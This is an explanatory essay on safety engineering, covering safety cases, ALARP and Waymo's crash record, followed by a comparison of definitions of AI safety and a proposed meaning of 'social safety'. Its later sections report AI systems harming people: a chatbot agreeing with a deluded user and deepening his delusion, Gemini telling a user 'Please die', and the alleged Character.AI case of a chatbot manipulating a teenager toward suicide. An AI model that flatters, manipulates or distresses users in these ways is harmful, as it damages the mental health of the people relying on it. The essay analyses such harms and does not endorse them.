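# Social safety for AI: what it could mean and how it could be assured

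## How is physical safety assured?

Safety assurance is the part of engineering concerned with showing people who did not build a system that it is safe enough to use. It developed around machinery that can kill, such as nuclear reactors, aircraft, railways, oil platforms and, more recently, driverless cars. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the problem because an AI system can do harm without touching anyone, for instance by feeding a user's delusion or weakening an institution that people depend on. "Social safety", which is not an established term, here means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm done through minds, relationships, social standing or institutions rather than through injury or damage to property. Engineers have had generally accepted methods for demonstrating physical safety for decades, but there is no such method for social safety.

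### Harm, hazard and risk

The harms that concern safety engineers are mostly death, injury, and damage to property or the environment, but increasingly include some psychological harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes the rest of its basic vocabulary from the international ISO/IEC Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In practice, engineers often use "hazard" for either a condition or an event that could lead to harm.

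When a delivery robot carries groceries along a pavement, its moving mass is a hazard. If it hits a pedestrian and breaks their ankle, the collision is the hazardous event and the broken ankle is the harm. To state the risk, an engineer has to estimate how often such collisions would happen and how badly they would hurt people.

No useful robot is free of risk, so its makers need some idea of how much risk is acceptable. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro, 2023) describes the approach of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. That definition depends on some public consensus about what is reasonable. *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, defines safety more strictly as freedom from accidents, meaning unplanned events that end in a loss. A crash is a failure of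 safety by Leveson's definition, but by Waymo's the system may still have been safe if people had good reason to accept the risk.

Safety is also a property of a whole system in a particular setting rather than of its individual components. Suppose the robot's software halts the wheels whenever its cameras give a confusing picture. Stopping is sensible on a wide pavement, but halfway across a road it leaves the robot standing in traffic. Waymo therefore looks for hazards in the car's design, its behaviour on the road, and the running of the fleet, including dealings with the world outside the company. Leveson's reasons why safety work so often disappoints include attention to technical components alone and the assumption that a system stays the same throughout its life.

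Engineers generally start by defining the boundaries of the system and its setting. They then list the hazards and remove those they can. Where a hazard has to stay, they make the harm less likely or less severe. A named person or organisation must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk, or spend more on reducing it. A hazard log records all this from early design until the system goes out of service.

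### The safety case

A safety case brings this work together in a single argument. It is usually defined as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Favaro quotes this definition from UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them, and developers of the most capable AI models have begun to borrow the idea.

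The top claim for the delivery robot might be that it is acceptably safe when delivering groceries on the pavements of one named town. That claim means little without its context: a loaded weight of 40 kg, a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, no operation on ice, a remote operator who can take over, and an agreed meaning for "acceptably safe". The makers then split the top claim into smaller ones, often one for each hazard.

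| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hits a pedestrian | It stops before contact | Braking tests; detection trials with children, wheelchair users and people carrying white canes |
| The robot strays into traffic | It enters the road only at mapped crossings and clears them in time | Crossing logs; simulated loss of positioning and of the network |
| The battery catches fire | A fault in one cell does not spread | Laboratory abuse tests |
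| Someone trips over a stopped robot | Pedestrians can see it, and staff remove it quickly | Visibility trials; response records |

There must also be a fifth claim, that the list of hazards is complete enough. The evidence for it would be the hazard analysis and the reports from trial operation. This claim is usually the hardest to support, because nobody can test for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

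The first row shows how the reasoning works. Say the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. At top speed it travels 0.3 metres before the brakes act and another 0.45 metres while braking, for a total of 0.75 metres. If its sensors reliably detect a child two metres away, the claim looks sound. But a reviewer might ask what happens if wet leaves cut the braking to 0.5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance would then grow to about 2.5 metres, and the claim would fail. Assurance engineers call this a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. The makers could answer it by limiting the robot to 0.8 metres per second in wet weather, which brings the stopping distance back down to 0.8 metres, but they would then need evidence that the robot can tell when the pavement is wet.

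Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claims are called "goals". A "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, "context" boxes hold the conditions, and the branches end in "solutions", which point to test results or other data. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. In the other notation, claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), an argument explains why a piece of evidence is relevant to a claim. The argument is easy to leave out by mistake. Feakins and colleagues found a published CAE diagram for an AI system with no argument between the evidence and the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, so a reader could accept every test result and still not know why the claim should follow.

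### What testing alone can prove

It is tempting to skip the argument and simply run the robot until everyone is satisfied. The difficulty is the number of trials. Let *p* be the true probability that the robot fails on any one road crossing. If crossings are independent of one another, the chance of *n* crossings in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

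(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand road crossings without a failure show only that the robots' failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the makers need about 300,000 crossings without a failure, which would take ten robots 300 days at a hundred crossings each per day. If one crossing fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of crossings, so the makers would need about 470,000 crossings.

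Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are representative and independent and that the robot does not change. Crossings made in a dry summer provide little evidence about safety in November, and 300,000 passes over the same quiet junction are not independent. After a software update, the old trials count only to the extent that someone can argue the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. For rare and serious failures, testing has to be combined with reasons drawn from the design, such as a motor that cannot exceed walking pace whatever the software commands. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aviation. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and the fact that test aircraft did not crash is one of several parts of the argument for their safety.

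### As low as reasonably practicable

Even with a good estimate of the residual risk, the makers still have to decide whether it is low enough. British law has a test for this. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test is the source of the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

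ALARP deliberately favours safety over cost. A softer bumper might cost the robot's operator £50,000 a year and prevent injuries valued at £20,000 a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the operator has to show that a cost 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and may well fail. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has published no formula for what ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, and says only that the ratio should rise with the risk. It also refuses to consider whether a particular firm can afford the measure. Most day-to-day decisions don't involve this calculation, because inspectors compare what a firm does with recognised good practice.

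HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set out two boundaries for risks of death, and ALARP operates between them. Above the upper boundary, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. HSE put that boundary at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom the risk is imposed in the wider interest of society. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between the two boundaries, people tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided it is ALARP.

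HSE says these figures are guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and acknowledges that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even construction, a dangerous trade, had a fatality rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, far below the limit. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, object to how industry has since used the numbers. An average can also hide a risk concentrated on one group. Between 1994/95 and 1998/99, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still stepped up enforcement, because unscrupulous landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk.

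Risks to many people at once call for a separate judgement. HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on what ministers had judged just tolerable for the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. HSE also recognises loss of public trust as a harm that can follow when a risk is realised, but says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an elderly person. Even in physical safety, then, numerical limits rest on political judgements and cover only some of the harms people care about.

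### Injuries, miles and a baseline

Physical safety has outcomes that can be counted, and Waymo's record in American cities is the fullest recent example. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported in Fortune that by the company's own analysis its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. According to the figures Waymo publishes, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, that is roughly 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

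The comparison uses the number of injuries, the miles driven and the human crash rate. Dividing injuries by miles keeps a growing fleet from seeming more dangerous just because it drives more. The human crash rate is the baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the system. The baseline took the most work to build. Waymo's analysts used police crash records from the areas where its cars operate, left out freeways, gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the baseline drops to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage is still around 74%.

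An outside check supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for other companies, which have to report their crashes but not their mileage.

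Evidence is weaker for rarer harms, even at this scale. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a crash causing serious injury, which the company's tables show as a 100% reduction. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human benchmark there of 0.22. The Atlanta miles alone therefore do not show that Waymo is safer in this respect. The 67 million miles in Los Angeles, also without serious injuries, are comfortably enough to show it.

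Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different doubt with Fortune: the software and the cars keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer on the road. Quartz (2026) reported a further limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Before Waymo releases a version of the software, it argues in a safety case that its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the safety case was right, and does not offer the comparison as proof that the cars are safe enough.

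### Who can say no

A safety case would carry little weight if only its authors read it. Standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62425 for railway electronics set out what a competent case contains. Some laws require a safety case, as British regulations of 1992 did for offshore oil and gas installations. When a firm has to submit a safety case to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), HSE may reject the case, ask for a different design or stop the work if the design does not reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

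California used such powers in November 2026. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless declared the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways until Waymo can show that they respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and fixes. The 82% figure could not support Waymo's case because its benchmark excludes freeways. The regulator could recognise a hazardous event without waiting for an injury, because everyone already understood how a car in a construction closure might kill a worker.

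When the precautions fail, accident investigators find out why, and their reports lead to changes in standards and design. One of those reports also contains the most damaging evidence against safety cases.

### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), harshly criticised the aircraft's safety case. It took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had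 flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. At an Oil & Gas UK conference in 2013, Haddon-Cave recalled that outsourcing the job had produced a large amount of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe when it "manifestly was not".

Leveson regards this as a weakness of the method as well as of the people. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She maintains that an ingenious author can always find some argument for safety, and that there is almost no evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Her contribution to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. *Confirmation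 Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accepted in 2020 that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They rejected some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only write a safety case once development is over. They added that one could question the effectiveness of any safety activity in the same way, which is a fair reply to anyone who singles out safety cases but does not show that safety cases work. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in a 2014 mailing-list exchange why, if the bias is so serious, the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it. One possible answer is that they check designs against detailed rules informed by a long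 record of accidents, which leaves less room for a persuasive story to sway them.

In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the aircraft's loss. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he proposed a shorter "risk case", written by the operator's own staff and focused on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The more common remedy is hostile review by people whose job is to look for defeaters.

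Leveson doubts that review is enough. She wrote on the same mailing list in 2014 that regulators were setting safety goals without the engineering techniques to determine whether anyone had met them, and that no reviewer can make up for inadequate methods of analysis. Nimrod is not the best example of her point, because the hazard was a hot pipe near a fuel leak, which a competent search would have found, according to Haddon-Cave. Her objection is strongest where even a determined reviewer would not know what to inspect.

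## What could "social safety" mean for an AI system?

A reviewer of the delivery robot knows to look for outcomes such as a broken ankle or a battery fire. But people who work on AI disagree about which outcomes to look for when harm occurs through minds, relationships or institutions. Four cases illustrate the disagreement. A chatbot keeps agreeing with a user who believes that strangers are sending him coded messages, and his delusion deepens. A hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. A political group uses a language model to write thousands of false stories about an election. A companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or lover, is such easy company that its user stops seeing her friends.

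Hardly anyone has tried to define "social safety". *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020) defines a similar term, "community safety", as people being able to go about daily life without fear or risk of harm, but proposes it only as a measure of how safe people feel. The other serious candidates are definitions of related terms, above all "AI safety", which has no agreed meaning either. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop defined safety differently but agreed that it depends on context, including whether a fault hurts one person or a whole society.

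Whether a system counts as safe can depend on the definition. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treats discrimination as a safety problem, whereas SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. The biased hiring tool could therefore meet the bill's standard but not the Blueprint's. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different communities share loosely without agreeing on what it is.

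### Habli's definition

The plainest definition comes from the University of York, where several of the main contributors to this debate work. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) proposes "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The wording comes from physical safety, as does the need for somebody to judge which risks are acceptable. Habli regards that judgement as social and wants anyone who makes it to state to whom the risk is acceptable and given what other considerations.

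The definition leaves open whether "harm" includes more than the physical, psychological and environmental damage that engineers already count. Habli does not decide whether discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions belong to AI safety or to the broader field of responsible AI. In either case, Habli argues that engineers should consider them systematically and include them in safety work where there is a causal connection. One reason is that a safety measure can itself unjustly restrict people's freedom or worsen an existing inequality.

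### Physical and psychological harm only

A larger York group that includes Habli has since argued, in *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), that AI safety should cover only physical and psychological harm. The group assigns social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms to "ethical AI". This excludes systemic harm, meaning harm to groups, institutions or social structures that nobody could identify from any one person's case.

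They give several reasons for including psychological harm. AI systems plainly cause it, as when Google's Gemini chatbot, given a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents, told the user "Please die." Less obviously, Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service, could wear clinicians out by taking all the easy consultations and leaving them only the hard ones. Lawmakers have also recognized psychological harm in regulating social media. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defined harm as physical or psychological. Finally, psychologists already have ways to measure distress, and the group thinks existing risk assessments could include them. It illustrates this with a simple hazard diagram.

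The group excludes systemic harm mainly because safety engineers cannot assess it. Such harm is indirect and slow, and it depends on political decisions, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system. A tester can find out whether a chatbot insults people, but testing its answers will not show whether it will weaken trust in elections over ten years.

Fearnley and colleagues describe safe AI systems as a subset of ethical ones, but their reasoning implies that ethical systems are a subset of safe ones. If controlling physical and psychological harm is necessary for an ethical system but not sufficient, every ethical system is safe and some safe systems are unethical. The hiring tool could be one of them. Its makers could write a sound safety case for it while it continued to discriminate against women.

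### Does the line hold?

Psychological harm has diffuse causes too. A chatbot may contribute to a person's depression, but so may debt, a divorce or a bad job. To show that psychological risk has become easier to assess, Fearnley and colleagues cite research that includes a study of income inequality and mental illness and official statistics on depression and the cost of living. Both sources link suffering to the kind of economic structure that the group considers too diffuse for safety engineers to handle. Burnout among Dora's clinicians would likewise depend on how a hospital shared out the remaining work.

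The definition also includes systemic harm when it distresses individuals. The group supposes that people whom AI systems wrongly refused care, accused of debt or caused to be arrested must have suffered psychologically. Rejected job applicants can suffer in the same way, so the biased hiring tool does cause harm under this definition, but only their distress counts. If a woman never learns that the tool marked her down, she feels no distress about it and the assessment leaves out her loss of a fair chance, so the tool would count as safer if its makers hid its bias better.

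The exclusion also fits poorly with the group's own precedent. Fearnley and colleagues cite environmental damage, which safety assessments once left out, to show that engineers can learn to handle unfamiliar harms with help from other disciplines. Engineers came to include pollution even though it can be slow and come from many sources. This suggests that an inability to assess a harm reflects the methods of the time and does not settle what safety means. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which builds on Leveson's work, treats safety as a property that emerges from technical, social and institutional parts together. This is a good reason to study institutions as causes of harm and as safeguards against it, although it does not provide a way to measure harm to an institution.

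There is still a case for drawing the line at psychological harm. It happens to individuals, whom a clinician can interview, follow for months and compare with people who never used the system. Nobody can study a democratic norm this way. But the difference is one of degree, and it is a better reason to start with psychological harm than to exclude all other harms from the definition of safety.

The low threshold for harm creates a separate difficulty. Fearnley and colleagues count any emotional or mental suffering or distress, down to passing frustration, sadness or anger, because a stricter test such as a medical diagnosis would miss much of what users go through. By this definition, a chatbot that frustrates a user by misunderstanding a question three times in a row has harmed them. The group accepts this because it considers a system unsafe only when the risk of harm is unacceptable.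 Whether a system is safe then depends almost entirely on which risks are acceptable. HSE could express its boundaries for death as a number per year, but the group proposes no level of sadness or frustration at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

Habli and another member of the group, John McDermid, also worked on an earlier paper, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). It lists psychological harm together with invasion of privacy, discriminatory bias and economic exclusion, and treats how to measure all four, and how much risk of each is tolerable, as open research questions. If that is right, psychological harm has more in common with the harms that Fearnley and colleagues exclude than with a physical injury such as a broken ankle.

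### Every harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take the opposite approach. They argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. It covers bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy, as well as terrorism and human extinction.

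The Safety Conception defines a field of research, so it would have to be adapted to judge whether a system such as a chatbot is safe. The adapted version would call a system safe if its risk of every kind of harm were acceptable, which is Habli's definition with "harm" read as widely as possible.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge definitions of AI safety by whether they explain what the field's central projects have in common and whether they help to reduce harm. On the first criterion, they object to two definitions narrower than their own. One limits AI safety to future catastrophes, but they argue that much of the technical work has no special connection to catastrophe. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on. Some feared catastrophes, such as permanent political disempowerment, are also larger versions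 of harms that researchers already study. The other definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which they argue would exclude philosophical work on the goals of advanced AI and many proposals for regulation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They imagine a research community for each definition and conclude that theirs, the Safety Conception, would prevent the most harm. But they assume that people in that community rank projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, which almost guarantees the result. Real funders and regulators have limited attention, and a wider remit might spread it thinner. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first wherever it deserved to, but this again assumes that people rank the work correctly.

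Even this wide definition leaves out questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, openness that people value for its own sake, and justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed. An AI judge might reach accurate, consistent verdicts and harm nobody, and people could still object that no one had the right to appoint it. The widest definition also depends on measurement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on AI safety assumes that an outcome is harmful and that somebody with enough information could measure it. Researchers who dispute either assumption, for instance by doubting that anyone can measure fairness, are often working outside the field.

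*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) is nearly as broad and does describe a property of systems. It defines AI safety as the ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes to "individuals, environments, or institutions". The word "unintended" excludes the political group's false stories, since the group means to mislead voters. The definition would cover the same stories if a news app invented them by mistake, although voters who believed them would be equally misled. Habli draws a similar boundary by treating malicious harm as a security event.

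### The overreach objection

Critics of wide definitions fear that "safety" will come to mean everything good. After the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas observed that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun" (University of Oxford, 2023). Fearnley and colleagues quote him in support of their narrower definition, but they omit his next sentence, in which he hopes the stretching is an admission that the earlier focus on human extinction was too narrow.

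*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) is less ambivalent. Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, compares AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects OSHA to prevent discrimination at work or to look after people who have lost their jobs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans should have different names. Someone who attended a White House advisory committee meeting told him they also worried that a wide definition mixes political subjects, such as content moderation, with less political ones, such as biological weapons.

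These critics have a point about workload and clarity. A team that must assess every bad outcome may assess none of them well, and a safety claim that covers everything is hard to check. The political worry is also legitimate, because almost everyone agrees that a crushed hand is bad, but people disagree bitterly about which statements on an election are false enough for a company to suppress.

However, the comparison with OSHA works only because OSHA can leave discrimination at work to another US agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If a harm from AI falls outside "safety" and no other body has a duty to look for it, nobody has to assess it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that people who know how to prevent an excluded harm lose their place in research budgets and policy discussions. Britain may be an example. Its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute,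 used to list biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. In February 2025, as the government was recasting AI safety as mainly a question of security, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that a narrower definition might leave out ethical concerns such as bias.

This reply is stronger in some of the four cases than in others. Many countries already have laws and enforcement bodies to deal with discrimination in hiring, so leaving it out of safety does less damage. Rules that protect friendships from companion apps are newer and patchier. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's 2026 measures on humanlike AI services call for preventing both overdependence and the replacement of social interaction. It also finds that AI rules in general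 cover emotional harm only in part. The reply also shows only that somebody should assess these harms, and gives no reason to think that safety engineers would be good at it.

### Concept creep

The spread of words like "safety" is an example of what the psychologist Nick Haslam in 2016 called "concept creep", the gradual widening of ideas connected with harm. One of his examples was "bullying", which researchers in the 1970s used for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later came to include milder cases, such as single or unintentional acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to include new kinds of case, such as adults at work and messages online, which he calls horizontal creep.

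Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, find both kinds of creep in AI safety. They class biased hiring, AI-made political falsehoods and human extinction as horizontal creep, and a chatbot that worsens a user's mental health as vertical creep. On their account, Yudkowsky's own concern with extinction has contributed to the widening of the term that he objects to. Displaced friendships could count as either. The loss of a friendship would be a new kind of harm (horizontal), while the loneliness that follows would be a milder version of an old one (vertical).

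They measure the creep from a baseline in which safety engineers already counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma. *Risk of What?*, an earlier paper they both co-wrote, instead treats physical harm as the conventional scope of safety and psychological factors as marginal. If the later baseline is right, the proposal in *Risk of What?* mostly lowers an existing threshold for psychological harm, so it is more modest than it first appears.

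Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the wider meaning. It encourages people to look at how different risks interact, and it requires the author of a safety case to state which harms the case covers, whom it protects and how much of one harm somebody accepted to reduce another. They also see drawbacks in it. Researchers who work on injustice and those who work on extinction now argue over who owns the field, and the word risks the overload and vagueness that Albergotti fears. Blurred boundaries can also help a company present a more capable model as a safer one, which is known as "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli decline to judge whether the broadening of the word is good or bad overall. Their caution is reasonable, because the history of a word cannot show whether its newer uses are mistaken. They recommend that everyone who uses the word "safety" state what they mean by it.

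### Ethical harm in BS 8611

Fields other than AI safety have defined some of the same harms. BS 8611, a British standard, guides designers through the ethical risks of robots. According to *RoboTed* (2020), it defines an ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise" people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. The standard describes 20 ethical hazards and risks. The societal ones include deception, addiction, and loss of trust, privacy and employment. It also lists anthropomorphisation, the tendency to treat a machine as if it were a person.

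The definition is broad enough to cover all four cases, although BS 8611 concerns robots and none of the four systems is a robot. However, the definition doesn't clearly separate harms from hazards, since something "likely to compromise" well-being sounds more like a hazard than a harm. The standard lists addiction as a hazard, but most people would call it a harm, so two assessors could classify it differently.

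The standard's publisher, BSI, also separates safety from ethics differently than Fearnley and colleagues do. Its page introducing the current edition, *BS 8611* (2023), leaves "safety elements" to safety standards and groups psychological hazards with social ones under ethics. Fearnley and colleagues group psychological harm with physical harm under safety.

### Affective safety

In a June 2026 proposal, Ifländer and colleagues define affective harm as an effect on someone's emotional states or functioning that damages their well-being, emotional autonomy, ability to manage their own emotions or ability to act as themselves. The effect counts as harm even if the person doesn't recognise it. They call a system affectively unsafe if, in normal use, it causes harm by working with or influencing people's emotions.

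They describe three types of harm. "Affective self-alienation" happens when long use of a system reshapes a person's feelings until they reflect the system's influence more than the person's own history and values. Fairness harms arise when a system misreads the emotions of a particular group, for instance by attributing anger to Black people more readily than to others. Relational harms arise when a system displaces human relationships or wears down the patience they require.

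This definition includes harms that would be left out by Fearnley and colleagues. The user of the companion app may be happy. She reports no suffering, so by their definition she has not been harmed so far. Ifländer and colleagues can still say that she has lost something, and they also count the loss to the friends she no longer sees, who never used the app. They describe harms to whole societies too, so affective safety covers both psychological and systemic harm.

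A definition that can overrule a person's own account needs a way to tell when it should. Marriages, religions and novels also change what people feel, and most people would not call every such change a harm. Ifländer and colleagues acknowledge that users' reports at the time cannot settle this and that the measures they would need do not exist. Their focus on emotion also leads to odd results in politics. A false story that makes voters furious would fall under their definition, but a false statistic that voters calmly believed might not, even if it changed more votes.

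### Psychological safety around robots

Researchers who study how people interact with robots use the term "psychological safety". *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes a 2017 definition by Lasota and colleagues, which requires that people perceive the interaction as safe and that nothing about the robot, including its movement, speech and social conduct, causes them discomfort or stress. Taken literally, this is stricter than any of the other definitions because it allows no discomfort. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) makes it more practical by raising the question of how much discomfort people would feel with a non-automated version. For example, a passenger who is nervous in a self-driving car may be just as nervous with a human driver.

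The first half of the definition is a problem because people can feel safe when they are not. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, recruited 23 residents, staff, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home to discuss a robot that would escort residents to therapy. Staff and relatives wanted it to give residents a sense of security, and one relative said it should seem to know where it was going, which a robot could do even when lost. The chatbot that agrees with a deluded user is a more dangerous example. The user feels understood and at ease, so the chatbot could meet both parts of the definition while he gets worse. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* argues that, in its field, perceived safety leaves out much of what matters.

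### The definitions compared

The table applies each definition to the four cases. "Yes" means only that the definition covers that kind of harm. Whether the system is unsafe may still depend on how likely and severe the harm is, and on whether anyone should accept it. The last row gives the working meaning of social safety.

| Definition | Chatbot deepens a delusion | Biased hiring tool | Mass-produced political falsehoods | Companion displaces friendships |
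|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habli: harm from the use of AI | Yes | Left open | Left open; a security event if malicious | Yes if the user's mental health suffers; otherwise left open |
| Fearnley and colleagues: physical and psychological harm | Yes | Only the applicants' distress | Only the readers' distress | Only if the user suffers |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini: all harm from AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if losing friends is a harm |
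| *AI Safety vs. AI Security*: unintended harm | Yes | Yes, unless someone intended the bias | No, because the group intends it | Yes, if it is a harm and nobody intended it |
| BS 8611: ethical harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ifländer and colleagues: affective harm | Yes | Only if it misreads applicants' emotions | Yes, if they work through emotion | Yes, for the user and her friends |
| Robot research: feeling unsafe, discomfort or stress | No, if the user feels safe and at ease | Only applicants' stress in using it | No | No, if the user feels safe and at ease |
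| Working meaning of social safety | Yes, through minds | Yes, through social standing | Yes, through institutions | Yes, through relationships |

Almost every definition covers the delusion. Definitions differ on whether to cover the hiring tool and the political falsehoods because much of the harm falls on groups or institutions. They also differ on the companion app because, under some of them, a contented person can't be suffering harm.

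### A working meaning

The working meaning of social safety covers harm done through minds, relationships, social standing or institutions. It keeps Habli's structure of risk and acceptability and is broad enough for all four cases. It also covers deliberate harm, because false stories harm an election whatever their author intended. Because the meaning is so broad, some of the harms it includes may be impossible to assess, as Fearnley and colleagues expect.

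Under this definition, whether a harm falls under social safety depends on how it comes about, even when it involves both mind and body. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had manipulated her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into taking his own life. The company denied the allegation. His death is a physical harm, but if the allegation is true, it came about through his mind and so falls under social safety. Trauma from surviving a car crash falls under physical safety because a collision caused it.

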